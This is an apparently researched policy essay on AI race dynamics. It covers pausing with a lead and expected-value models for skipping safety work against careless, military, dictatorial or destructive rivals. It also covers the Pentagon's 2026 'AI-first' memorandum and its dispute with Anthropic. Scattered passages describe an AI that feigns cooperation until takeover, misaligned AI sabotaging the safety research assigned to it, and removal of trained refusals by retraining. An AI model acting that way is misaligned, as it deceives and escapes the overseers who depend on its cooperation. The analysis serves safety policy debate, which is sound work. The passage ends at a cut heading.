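A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead for safety and still finish first. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness calls this "cashing in" part of the lead and suggests extra alignment research as one use for it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

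Suppose a leader has 12 months of work left before it reaches a dangerous level of capability, and its rival has 18. The leader can pause for up to six months to do safety work before the rival catches up. If the rival has only 13 months left, the leader can pause for at most one. In the table, the leader starts a five-month pause today, except in the last row, where it waits until AI has sped up its research.

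| Situation | Leader finishes | Rival finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead | Month 17 | Month 18 |
| One-month lead | Month 17 | Month 13 |
| Six-month lead, but the rival steals the leader's model today | Month 17 | Month 12 |
| Six-month lead, and AI triples each side's speed for its last six months of work | Month 13 | Month 14 |

If a rival steals the leader's model, the leader loses its lead at once. The rival starts from the same position and doesn't pause, so it wins by five months. If the leader hadn't paused, the two would have tied, so skipping safety work doesn't restore the lead. A leader that plans to pause should therefore secure its model first. The AI Futures Project notes that pausing at a lower level of capability also leaves less for a rival to steal or copy.

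A rival that relies on copying the leader may slow down when the leader does. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. By those estimates, the leader could stop for 11 months and restart about a month ahead.

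Gan also works out how much safety that year could provide. In the scenario, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes its normal schedule. Because computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat its original schedule with one eighth of its chips instead of half. The least demanding plan of this kind that keeps the danger below roughly 1 per cent a month begins with 7.5 months of safety research. That fits within a year, but it is too long for a laboratory that is six months ahead of a rival that doesn't slow down.

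The result depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan says nobody has measured. If the research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the limit on danger and the 12-month limit on delay. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which regulation lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. Those figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a lead might allow a large reduction in risk without making AI safe.

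In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for AI capabilities to advance more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the current US lead. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation, which would slow China while US companies paused.

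If AI takes over much of the research, the timing of a pause matters more. In the last row of the table, the leader still finishes one month ahead. But if AI also triples the speed of safety research, the five-month pause produces the same amount of safety work as 15 months at the ordinary speed. This is a reason to save part of a lead until AI can help with safety. However, racing to reach that point gives researchers less time to use each model for safety research before a stronger one replaces it. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, doubling the speed of development halves that time.

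Waiting to pause also has risks. A late pause can't undo an earlier accident, and a misaligned AI might sabotage the safety research assigned to it. Misjudging the lead also does more damage, because when progress is three times as fast, a developer that restarts one month too late loses three months of progress at the ordinary rate.

A leader with many more chips might recover from such a mistake. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, having more chips becomes like having more researchers. Parrack considers two ways this advantage could fail: China might pool its computing power while US companies kept theirs separate, or export controls might stop working.

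## Is a hostile builder's AI worse than an accident?

A developer that spends part of its lead on safety may finish second. How bad that would be depends on who finishes first and what the winner wants. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might build a harmful AI on purpose, including armies, governments, criminals and doomsday cults. Most of them want power, money or information, so they need an AI that follows orders. Four kinds of rival matter most for the race argument:

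- A *careless developer* wants roughly what its competitors want but takes fewer precautions.
- A *weapon-building state* wants an AI that fights its enemies and obeys its commanders.
- A *regime seeking permanent rule* wants an AI that will keep its leaders in power for good.
- A *destructive group* wants to kill as many people as it can, or everyone.

### Which rivals need alignment?

A careless developer needs alignment as much as anyone, but underestimates how hard the problem is or how much it matters. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If such a developer's AI happens to work, the result may be almost as good as if a careful developer had won, but the danger is that it won't work.

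A state that wants a weapon needs an AI that obeys, because an army can't use a system that attacks its own troops. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe several parts of a military AI that could fail catastrophically, including its strategic planning, its control of weapons and its early-warning system. They expect false alarms to be harder for people to recognise when an AI raises them.

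Aligning a military AI with its builder would not make it safe for everybody else. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two military AIs, each built to kill the people on the other side. If both work as intended, together they could have the same effect as one AI built to kill everyone.

A regime that wants permanent rule needs alignment most of all. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that nobody could use AGI to establish a totalitarian dictatorship unless the AGI was aligned well enough to carry out their plans. They distinguish *static* alignment, in which an AI's goals match its owner's today, from *dynamic* alignment, in which its goals change along with the owner's. Suppose a dictator builds an AI to protect his government and later decides to arrest half his ministers. A statically aligned AI might protect the ministers from him. Permanent rule would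 require dynamic alignment through every change of policy and every succession.

A dictator who skips safety theory risks losing control of the AI that was supposed to keep him in power. He might still win the race. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage over one that rebels early, because a rebellious AI has to escape and improve itself at the same time. But they add that an AI could cooperate until it and its owners had taken over the world, and then turn on them. An AI that only appears aligned could therefore help the dictator gain power and later take it from him.

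A ruler who only wants better surveillance needs much less than this. Ordinary testing might be enough, though he would also gain far less than permanent control of the world.

A group that wants general destruction may not need alignment, since an accident would serve its purpose. A group with a particular plan needs some control, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think partial alignment could be enough for a single catastrophic misuse of a very powerful AI. But such groups are unlikely to lead the race, because they would have to overtake the largest AI companies and the states behind them. They are more likely to steal or misuse a model somebody else built. Finishing first doesn't protect against that, and hurrying may put a more powerful model within their reach.

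### Would a dictator take precautions?

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann study leaders with very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Psychologists have linked these traits, especially psychopathy, to extreme risk-taking. Althaus and Baumann conclude that such a leader would be more likely than others to ignore warning signs in an AI project and skip precautions, making an accident more likely. They also expect such leaders to be more willing to make threats and less willing to compromise, so conflicts with them would escalate more often.

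Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as reckless decisions and great-power wars, is "fairly weak". Historians may notice signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in others. Researchers also study psychopathy mostly in prisoners, who may have little in common with someone cunning enough to take over a country. Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain both came to power in autocratic systems and used it comparatively well, so knowing that a rival is an autocracy doesn't settle how bad its victory would be.

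Turchin and Denkenberger give another reason to expect recklessness. If most people who could launch a self-improving AI choose not to, the person who does is probably unusually power-hungry and willing to take risks. That person could as easily be a domestic developer as a foreign dictator.

### When skipping safety work pays

A simple formula gives the point at which a rival's victory is bad enough to justify skipping safety work. It is an illustration, because nobody knows the true values. Score the developer's own safe success as 1, an accident as 0 and the rival's victory as R. With safety work, the developer wins with probability q1, and its AI is safe with probability s1 if it wins. Without safety work, these probabilities are q0 and s0. The average scores are:

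- with safety work: q1·s1 + (1 − q1)·R
- without safety work: q0·s0 + (1 − q0)·R

If q0 is greater than q1, skipping safety work is better when

R < (q0·s0 − q1·s1) / (q0 − q1)

Suppose a careful developer has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and its AI would be 95 per cent likely to be safe. Haste raises the chance of winning to 70 per cent but lowers the chance of safety to 60 per cent. In 200 such races, the careful developer would win 100, 95 of them safely, while the hasty one would win 140, but only 84 safely. Haste therefore prevents 40 victories by the rival but loses 11 safe successes. If a safe success is worth 1 and an accident 0, haste is better only if R, the value of the rival's victory, is below −11/40, or −0.275, which is considerably worse than an accident.

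Now suppose haste raises the chance of winning to 80 per cent and lowers the chance of safety only to 85 per cent. In 200 races the hasty developer would win 160 and have 136 safe successes. Haste prevents 60 victories by the rival and adds 41 safe successes, so the threshold is 41/60, or about 0.68. Skipping safety work is then the better choice even against a fairly tolerable rival.

Most of the difference between the two examples comes from the accident risk. If the hasty developer in the first example had an 85 per cent chance of safety instead of 60, the threshold would rise from −0.275 to 0.6. If instead its chance of winning rose from 70 to 80 per cent, the threshold would rise only to about 0.02. So anyone who wants to justify haste needs a good estimate of how much danger it adds, even more than of how much it improves the odds of winning.

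If an accident in the first example means extinction, a group that wanted to kill everyone would score 0 if it succeeded, the same as an accident. That is above −0.275, so even the threat of such a group winning would not justify haste, because the developer's haste would cause more extinctions than it prevented.

The formula leaves out the risk of provoking a war, one of three dangers Rendall and colleagues name in a race to superintelligence. The other two are being overtaken and losing control of AI. States that feared a rival's growing power have sometimes attacked first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this would happen over AI, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it saw a rival about to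 gain a decisive advantage.

Even a small added risk of war can change whether haste is the better choice. In the second example, if R is 0.5, haste scores 0.78 and careful work 0.725. If haste also brought a 7 per cent chance of a war as bad as an accident, its advantage would disappear.

### The rival can have an accident too

Most of the rivals in *Creating Friendly AI* are careless, but Yampolskiy considers deliberate harm the more important problem in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). He sorts dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous (before or after release) and by the cause: somebody's intention, a mistake, the system's surroundings, or changes the system made to itself. He considers an AI designed to do harm the most dangerous kind because it can also have all the other faults. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) goes further and calls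 such an AI "just as likely" to have them.

Yampolskiy rightly points out that a system built to do harm is an exception to the argument that misalignment is a side effect engineers will fix. But we can't simply add the danger of a hostile builder to the danger of an accident, because if a dictator's AI escapes his control, the accident replaces the tyranny he had planned.

R therefore has to include the rival's own accident risk. If the rival's AI works with probability r, and its success is worth v to the developer, then R = r × v, because an accident scores 0. Here v is 1 minus enmity. The 2013 model used the same scale but stopped at an enmity of 1. At an enmity of 1.5, v is −0.5, so the rival's success is worse than an accident by half the gap between an accident and safe success.

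These invented values show how R might differ between rivals:

| Rival | Chance its AI works | Value of its success (v) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developer | 60% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Weapon-building state | 60% | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Regime seeking permanent rule | 60% | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| The same regime, taking fewer precautions | 30% | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Destructive group | Any | 0 | 0 |

In the second example, where the threshold is about 0.68, hurrying is the better choice against every rival in the table. In the first, it is better only against the regime whose AI works 60 per cent of the time. The case for hurrying to beat a regime gets weaker if the regime is more reckless, because it is more likely to cause an accident than to establish the tyranny that would make its victory worse than an accident.

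A tolerable rival's recklessness has the opposite effect. Suppose the rival's success is worth 0.8 and its AI is 90 per cent likely to work, so that R is 0.72. The developer in the second example should then work carefully. If the rival cuts its safety work and the chance that its AI works falls to 80 per cent, R drops to 0.64, and the developer now does better by rushing too. Two developers that would each accept losing to the other if it worked carefully can push each other into rushing this way.

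The probabilities also depend on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, haste does little damage, but a hostile regime is more likely to get an AI that obeys. If it is very hard, haste is far more dangerous, and the regime will probably lose control of its AI. In the next table, haste raises the developer's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, and the regime's success is worth −0.5.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
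|---|---|---|
| Developer's AI is safe, with safety work | 98% | 60% |
| Developer's AI is safe, without safety work | 85% | 10% |
| Regime's AI works | 80% | 10% |
| Average score with safety work | 0.290 | 0.275 |
| Average score without safety work | 0.475 | 0.055 |

Hurrying gains 0.185 if alignment is easy and loses 0.22 if it is hard, so a developer should hurry only if it thinks the chance that alignment is easy is above about 54 per cent. A person who wants to hurry because a dictator might build a perfectly obedient AI is assuming that alignment is achievable, even for a dictator who takes few precautions. That assumption may be right, but the person has to apply it to both sides.

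Some critics doubt that a misaligned AI would try to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two of their objections. An AI might gain little from extreme power that it couldn't get from a moderate amount, or it might act on habits learned in training rather than pursue a single goal. They answer that power is useful for many goals, and that an AI able to do every kind of intellectual work could plan and would notice how useful power is. But they consider the question open and say that settling it would take extensive empirical evidence. If the critics are right, haste is less dangerous than the hard case suggests, and a hostile builder is the greater worry.

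### Can a rival's victory be worse than extinction?

In the first example, rushing is worthwhile only if R is negative, which requires an enmity above 1. People sometimes reason this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who feared that "Better dead than Red" reasoning could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind.

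People who make such a judgment could have two different outcomes in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive and even prosper, but humanity loses any meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it. A regime that kept everyone obedient and well fed forever would be a catastrophe, but many people would still prefer it to everyone dying.

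Mass suffering is a much stronger reason for an enmity above 1. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an aligned AGI and technology that let him live forever. Nobody would be left to restrain him, and a sadistic ruler could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. Survival would not benefit a person whose whole life consisted of torture. If enough people lived like that for long enough, it's reasonable to think extinction would have been better.

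If a hostile regime wins, the likelihood of that outcome depends largely on who is in charge. Regimes often use terror to discourage opposition, so a ruler whose AI had made opposition impossible would have less need of it, though a sadist could still use it without that reason. Outsiders find it hard to judge what a ruler would do, and the ruler can change before the race is over.

One reply is that, unlike extinction, a tyranny may end. Compton's preference for Nazi slavery over the end of mankind makes most sense if slavery leaves some hope of freedom later. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a permanent tyranny −0.5, and a tyranny that eventually falls 0.8, because far more centuries would be free than unfree. A tyranny is then better than extinction on average if it has more than about a 38 per cent chance of ending.

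This reply works well for past tyrannies, which ended when rulers died, soldiers changed sides or enemies won wars, but less well for a regime with an aligned superintelligence. Robot soldiers would not change sides out of pity, an AI that read every message could find most conspirators, and an AI that followed a ruler's instructions could go on enforcing them after the ruler died.

But the regime's AI would have to stay aligned for centuries. Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI that starts out aligned may not stay that way, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. A dictator who skipped safety theory to win the race would be ill-equipped to prevent this. His loss of control wouldn't necessarily free anyone, because the AI might take over in his place.

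An accident wouldn't necessarily cause extinction either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "takeover catastrophe" both for human extinction and for a world in which people survive but have lost control of their future. Those survivors might suffer and never regain control, as people might under a tyranny, though a tyranny could also end.

An enmity above 1 is therefore coherent, and it is justified if the likely winner is both cruel and able to stay in power indefinitely. It is much harder to justify when the rival state is merely authoritarian or a military competitor. Yampolskiy notes that the West could see an AI built by the Islamic State to enforce its religious law as malevolent, and the Islamic State could see an AI built by the West to enforce liberal democracy the same way. If each side thinks the other's victory would be worse than extinction, each has a reason to accept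 an enormous accident risk, and people everywhere are exposed to both risks.

### Is victory at home safe?

In the formula, the developer's own safe success scores 1, which assumes the winners use their power well. Rendall and colleagues answer Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule by pointing out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators inside the United States. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human could be trusted with so much power.

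If there is a 10 per cent chance that an aligned AI ends up in the hands of a domestic tyrant, an outcome worth −0.5, the average value of a safe success falls from 1 to 0.85. This is still far better than a hostile regime's victory. But in the second example the threshold falls from about 0.68 to 0.58, so haste is worthwhile against fewer rivals. In the first it rises slightly, from −0.275 to about −0.23, because there is less to lose from an accident when success is worth less.

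Racing could also make it harder to prevent the abuse of AI within a country. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy, which would leave the public less able to debate how the government or a company uses its AI.

### Does safety theory help hostile builders?

If a dictator needs his AI to be aligned, researchers who work out how to align AI may be helping him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which also makes it more useful to people with harmful aims. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who can retrain a model can remove the refusals cheaply. *Representation engineering*, which alters a model's internal activity directly, can make a model more or less honest, and more or less inclined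 to seek power.

In *constitutional AI*, an AI model rather than people supplies the training feedback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote its developers' admission that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Safety researchers also want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct them if they have the wrong goals. Someone who stole the system or led a coup could use the same feature to give it new goals.

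In principle, researchers could avoid this by aligning AI with everyone's interests instead of its owner's. Such an AI might refuse to serve a dictator, and a sufficiently capable one might successfully resist him. But a dictator who controlled the model could use the same alignment techniques to change its goals, unless the AI could already stop him.

These techniques are useful only to someone with a model to apply them to. Anyone who can send messages to a model can try to trick it into breaking its rules, but altering its internal activity requires the weights. A developer that publishes its weights, or lets spies steal them, therefore helps a hostile builder more than one that publishes a paper on alignment.

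Keeping safety theory secret might deter some hostile builders. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that without a known way to control AI, even a rational person willing to take large risks would put off using it. But this would deter only a dictator who understood the danger. The reckless leaders Althaus and Baumann describe might go ahead anyway and cause an accident.

Rendall and colleagues favour sharing solutions to alignment, because no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This is a good precedent for helping an enemy avoid an accident, but the Soviet Union already had working bombs. A solution to alignment could give a regime seeking permanent rule the control it needs to use a superintelligence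 as a weapon.

The effect of publishing depends on which rival is likely to win. Suppose publication raises the chance that a rival's AI works from 30 to 80 per cent. If the rival is a careless developer whose success is worth 0.9, the expected value rises from 0.27 to 0.72. If it is a regime whose success is worth −0.5, the expected value falls from −0.15 to −0.40. If the rival must be one of these two, publishing is better when the chance that it is the careless developer exceeds about 36 per cent. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in the theory, which secrecy prevented in the Manhattan Project.

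The kind of safety work matters too. Evidence that a design will escape its owner's control is worth giving to anyone, even a dictator, because it gives him a reason to stop. Sharing it is like warning wartime Germany that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see less danger in research on *robustness*, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual inputs or someone tries to trick it. They expect many forms of regulation, such as independent risk assessments and liability for harm, to reduce both accidents and misuse.

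The case for caution is stronger for methods that give whoever holds a model precise control over its goals. A developer could share those methods first with other careful developers and protect them as closely as its model weights. It would still have to do the research, because otherwise its own AI could escape control as easily as a dictator's.

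## The Pentagon's demand for speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent senior commanders a six-page strategy for making the armed forces "AI-first". He described military AI as a race that the United States was already leading. He meant a lead in "integrating this technology", so the race is to use AI rather than to build it first. He named no rival country in the public text and did not estimate the size of the lead.

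### What Hegseth ordered

Most of the Department of War memorandum is about removing delays. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI projects, to measure how quickly its leading projects get software into use. He wanted the forces to have new commercial models within 30 days of public release and officials to approach risk "as if we were at war".

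Hegseth also ordered a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, including the department's own rules. He did not exempt any safety tests from this power.

Hegseth seems to consider testing one of the barriers. He called for an end to "blockers to data sharing" and then listed security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He could have meant that something was holding up the testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he saw testing as one of those policies.

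Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their mission. Hegseth did not order a count of accidents or near misses, although a good measure of mission impact might include some of them.

The strategy starts with seven projects whose stakes vary widely. They include the GenAI.mil platform and Agent Network, which develops AI agents to help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth gave every project six months to produce a first demonstration and expected "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". An office can work that way with a chatbot that drafts travel forms, but if an agent picks the wrong target, people may die before anyone learns from the mistake.

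### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, and his only argument for the comparison was that speed wins races.

Hegseth may have meant alignment in the technical sense, since the phrase is common among AI researchers and his next paragraph is about adopting new AI models. But he may have meant agreement within the bureaucracy, in which case he was telling offices to stop waiting until everyone agreed. Officials often use the word this way. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth ordered that existing AI guidance align with his directives. In February, the head of the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, said that building AI "demands alignment, trust, and a willingness to make hard calls", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From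 Using Anthropic's AI*.

Hegseth's speech at SpaceX on 12 January gives the bureaucratic reading some support. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he repeated that "speed wins" and presented the AI office's new team as a "catalyst for change in this department". He complained more about how the department works than about how AI models behave.

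The technical reading is still more likely, because the risks of misaligned AI are a standard topic in AI policy, while few people would think to weigh the risks of disagreement between offices against losing a race. But one undefined word is weak evidence that Hegseth had considered alignment research and decided against it. If he meant the bureaucracy, the memorandum supports the race argument only through the pressure it puts on testing.

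Even in the technical sense, the sentence could be close to a truism. No current model is perfectly aligned, so a military that waited for perfection would never use AI. But Hegseth set no limit on how imperfect a model can be for a particular job, which is what matters.

A single rule about speed and alignment can't be right for both supply work and missile warning. Suppose a supply office handles 1,000 requests a day, and a new model cuts its error rate from 5 per cent to 3. Adopting the model 60 days sooner prevents 1,200 errors, so haste is worthwhile unless the skipped tests would have caught something worse. But if officers use the same model to interpret missile warnings, one false alarm could start a war.

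### How a purchasing rule can reach a developer

Hegseth's memorandum doesn't tell companies how to train a model or how long to test it. The 30-day deadline runs from public release, so a company could meet it without cutting any safety work by delaying the public launch until the military version was also ready.

The deadline puts more pressure on the government's own checks. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these checks. Each time Anthropic supplies a new version of Claude, cloud providers and the department test the model's security and evaluate its behaviour before approving it for operations. If they first receive the model on the day of its release, they have 30 days to complete the tests and approve it.

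Hegseth's rules about what models say could have more effect on training. He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and he ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" to be used as a main criterion in future purchases. A developer whose model failed the benchmarks would probably have to retrain it. Retraining needn't damage alignment, since safety researchers also want truthful answers, but the rules give the Pentagon a say in how the company trains its model.

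He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The department was already demanding such terms from Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, according to Lin's order, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions before Claude could be added to GenAI.mil.

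Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the department's use of Claude. Its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

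On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

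Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them six months to phase the products out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. One of the laws he relied on defines supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, no American company had received that designation before. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's largest rivals, said it had signed a deal with the Pentagon.

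The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic and using Claude after it announced the break. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The military was using Claude in its war with Iran at the time. An internal order gave units and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, with exemptions only for critical work that had no viable alternative. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish by 1 September, which TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) described as earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline.

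Meanwhile, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which is particularly good at finding weaknesses in software. Lin says news reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

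That autumn, MeriTalk's article *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael was less absolute on 20 November. When asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using the model for "war activities", supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refused to do. Neither answer makes clear whether the NSA still uses Mythos.

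Two courts have reached opposite results, because the department used two different laws and Anthropic challenged each separately. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

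On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and contract work.

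On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

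### Permitted uses and alignment research

The dispute shows that the department will punish a supplier that limits what the military may do with its product, but it shows much less about alignment research. Lin described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: alignment training, safeguards that detect harmful activity, and a usage policy. The department objected to the usage policy, which in its contract was a promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. In Lin's account of the negotiations, officials never asked the company to do less alignment training.

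In this dispute, Hegseth evidently cared more about control over Claude's use than about speed. When he banned Claude, it was the only AI model in the military's classified systems, and defence officials acknowledged that removing it would be complex, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Halts Federal Use of Anthropic's Claude*. If speed had mattered most, he could have accepted the two restrictions and kept the model.

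Still, the pressure could reach training indirectly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's role in training the model and on times Claude had reportedly refused government requests. A supplier that wants to avoid the same label now has a reason to train its models to refuse less. Some refusals are mistakes. For example, the government complained about refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to correct them. But developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a company worried about its contracts might weaken both kinds of refusal.

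Companies may also become less open about their models' faults. In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and could contain hidden biases. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a large part of why alignment is hard, and it affects every supplier's models. If Hegseth meant alignment in the technical sense, his department told commanders in January to accept the problem, then cited a very similar one against one company in March.

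Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank allied with Trump supported the Pentagon in November by citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. Other developers could conclude that publishing evidence of risk is bad for business. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would chill "professional debate" about the technology's risks.

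The financial threat goes well beyond one contract. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the government's actions. Yet the company was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public in November, so a leading developer can refuse the Pentagon and survive, though a small one that depends on military contracts might not.

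### The case for buying faster

The department is right that a country can lead in building AI and still give its soldiers old tools. Mozilla puts open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier, so if American forces needed a year to approve each new model, an enemy using open-weight models could be six to nine months ahead of them. Military approval can be slow. Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work took 18 months, although a company doesn't have to repeat that process for every model.

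Delay also creates safety risks. Hegseth wrote that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". Where that is true, slow approval leaves people relying on an older model that makes more mistakes. He didn't show that any adversary adopts AI faster than the United States, but China's government has set national targets for adoption, so the concern is reasonable.

Officials also have a good argument about permitted uses. They say the law and elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Michael said he wanted to use AI without having to call Amodei for permission to shoot down drone swarms. He claimed that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed such calls as a way to get exceptions to their rules. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if an exception did require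 a phone call, the process would be too slow to help against a swarm that arrives in minutes.

The appeals court gave this sort of concern a lot of weight in April, when it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

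Anthropic's strongest reply is that a lawful use can still be unsafe. The law may allow a commander to let an AI choose targets even though the AI can't yet do so reliably. The company based its objection to autonomous weapons on what it learned from training and testing Claude, which is the kind of knowledge a buyer in a hurry most needs. The court docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

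Critics of the memorandum can accept that procurement is too slow and still object to treating tests as part of the delay. The department could drop duplicate paperwork but keep the tests that show how a model fails, and test models for weapons and early warning longer than office software. If it also asked suppliers for access three months before public release, it could test a model for four months and still meet Hegseth's deadline. The memorandum allows this, but it also allows the Barrier Removal Board to waive the tests. Hegseth asked for monthly reports on speed but not on test results.

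## What AI companies have done under pressure

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop developing AI if its safeguards weren't ready. Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum the same day, but that dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not how Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the promise was competition from other AI developers in general, not from a foreign military. This is the clearest public case of a leading developer weakening a safety commitment because of rivals, though there is no public evidence that Anthropic did less safety work afterwards.

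### Promises to stop

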